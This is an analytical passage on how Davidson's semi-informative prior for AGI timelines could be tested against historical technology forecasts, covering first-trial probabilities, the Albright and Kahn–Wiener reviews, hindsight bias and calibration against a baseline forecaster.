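A better test of an ignorance prior would use many goals that people set long ago, including those they never reached. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson suggests that future research could list the things people in 1920 thought would be big deals in the twentieth century, apply the formula to them, and check whether the forecasts were well calibrated. He also suggests collecting technologies that seemed wildly ambitious when people predicted them between about 1850 and 1920, and using the share that came true to set the first-trial probability. Nobody appears to have published results from either exercise.

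Even a short list could be useful. Suppose it had 50 goals, and that serious work on all of them began in 1920. With one virtual success, the formula implies the following numbers of successes by 2000:

| First-trial probability | Chance for each goal | Expected successes among 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1000 | 7% | 4 |
| 1/300 | 21% | 11 |
| 1/50 | 62% | 31 |

If the goals are independent, chance would move the middle figure by about three either way, so the list would separate these values fairly well. The AGI record since 1956 barely distinguishes 1/300 from 1/1000, because seventy years without success had a probability of 81% at 1/300 and 93% at 1/1000.

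Albright's review comes closest to a finished test. For a 33-year horizon, the formula gives each innovation a 10% chance of arriving if the first-trial probability is 1/300 and a 40% chance if it is 1/50. About 45% arrived, which would need a first-trial probability of about 1/41. An even larger share of the military technologies in Kott and Perconti's review arrived. Taken at face value, both reviews suggest that 1/300 is much too low.

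These forecasts are weak evidence about AGI because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely, and the experts could count loosely worded ones, such as "multiple applications for lasers", as achieved. Kahn and Wiener's 25 less likely possibilities would be a closer match to AGI. A list from 1920 would have a similar problem unless it included goals that many people at the time considered far-fetched.

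Another difficulty is that whoever runs the test already knows which technologies succeeded. AI Impacts' *Description vs simulated prediction* explains that it is hard to work out what someone would have forecast just before nuclear weapons appeared, because the judgement has many parts, and that other people can't easily check the answer. Davidson's method requires several judgements of this kind, including when serious work began and how likely the goal was to be impossible. A researcher who remembers that antibiotics succeeded and cheap fusion power didn't might, without noticing the bias, choose a late start date for antibiotics and a high chance of impossibility for fusion.

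It would help to fix the inputs by a mechanical rule before looking up any outcomes. The start date might be the year the first scientific society devoted to the goal was founded. It would also help to score the formula against another forecaster, because good calibration alone would prove little here too. If all 50 goals have the same start date and first-trial probability, the formula gives them all the same chance, so it could be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which goals people would reach first. To test whether it can, the list needs goals of different ages, and the formula has to beat a forecaster who gives every goal the same probability.
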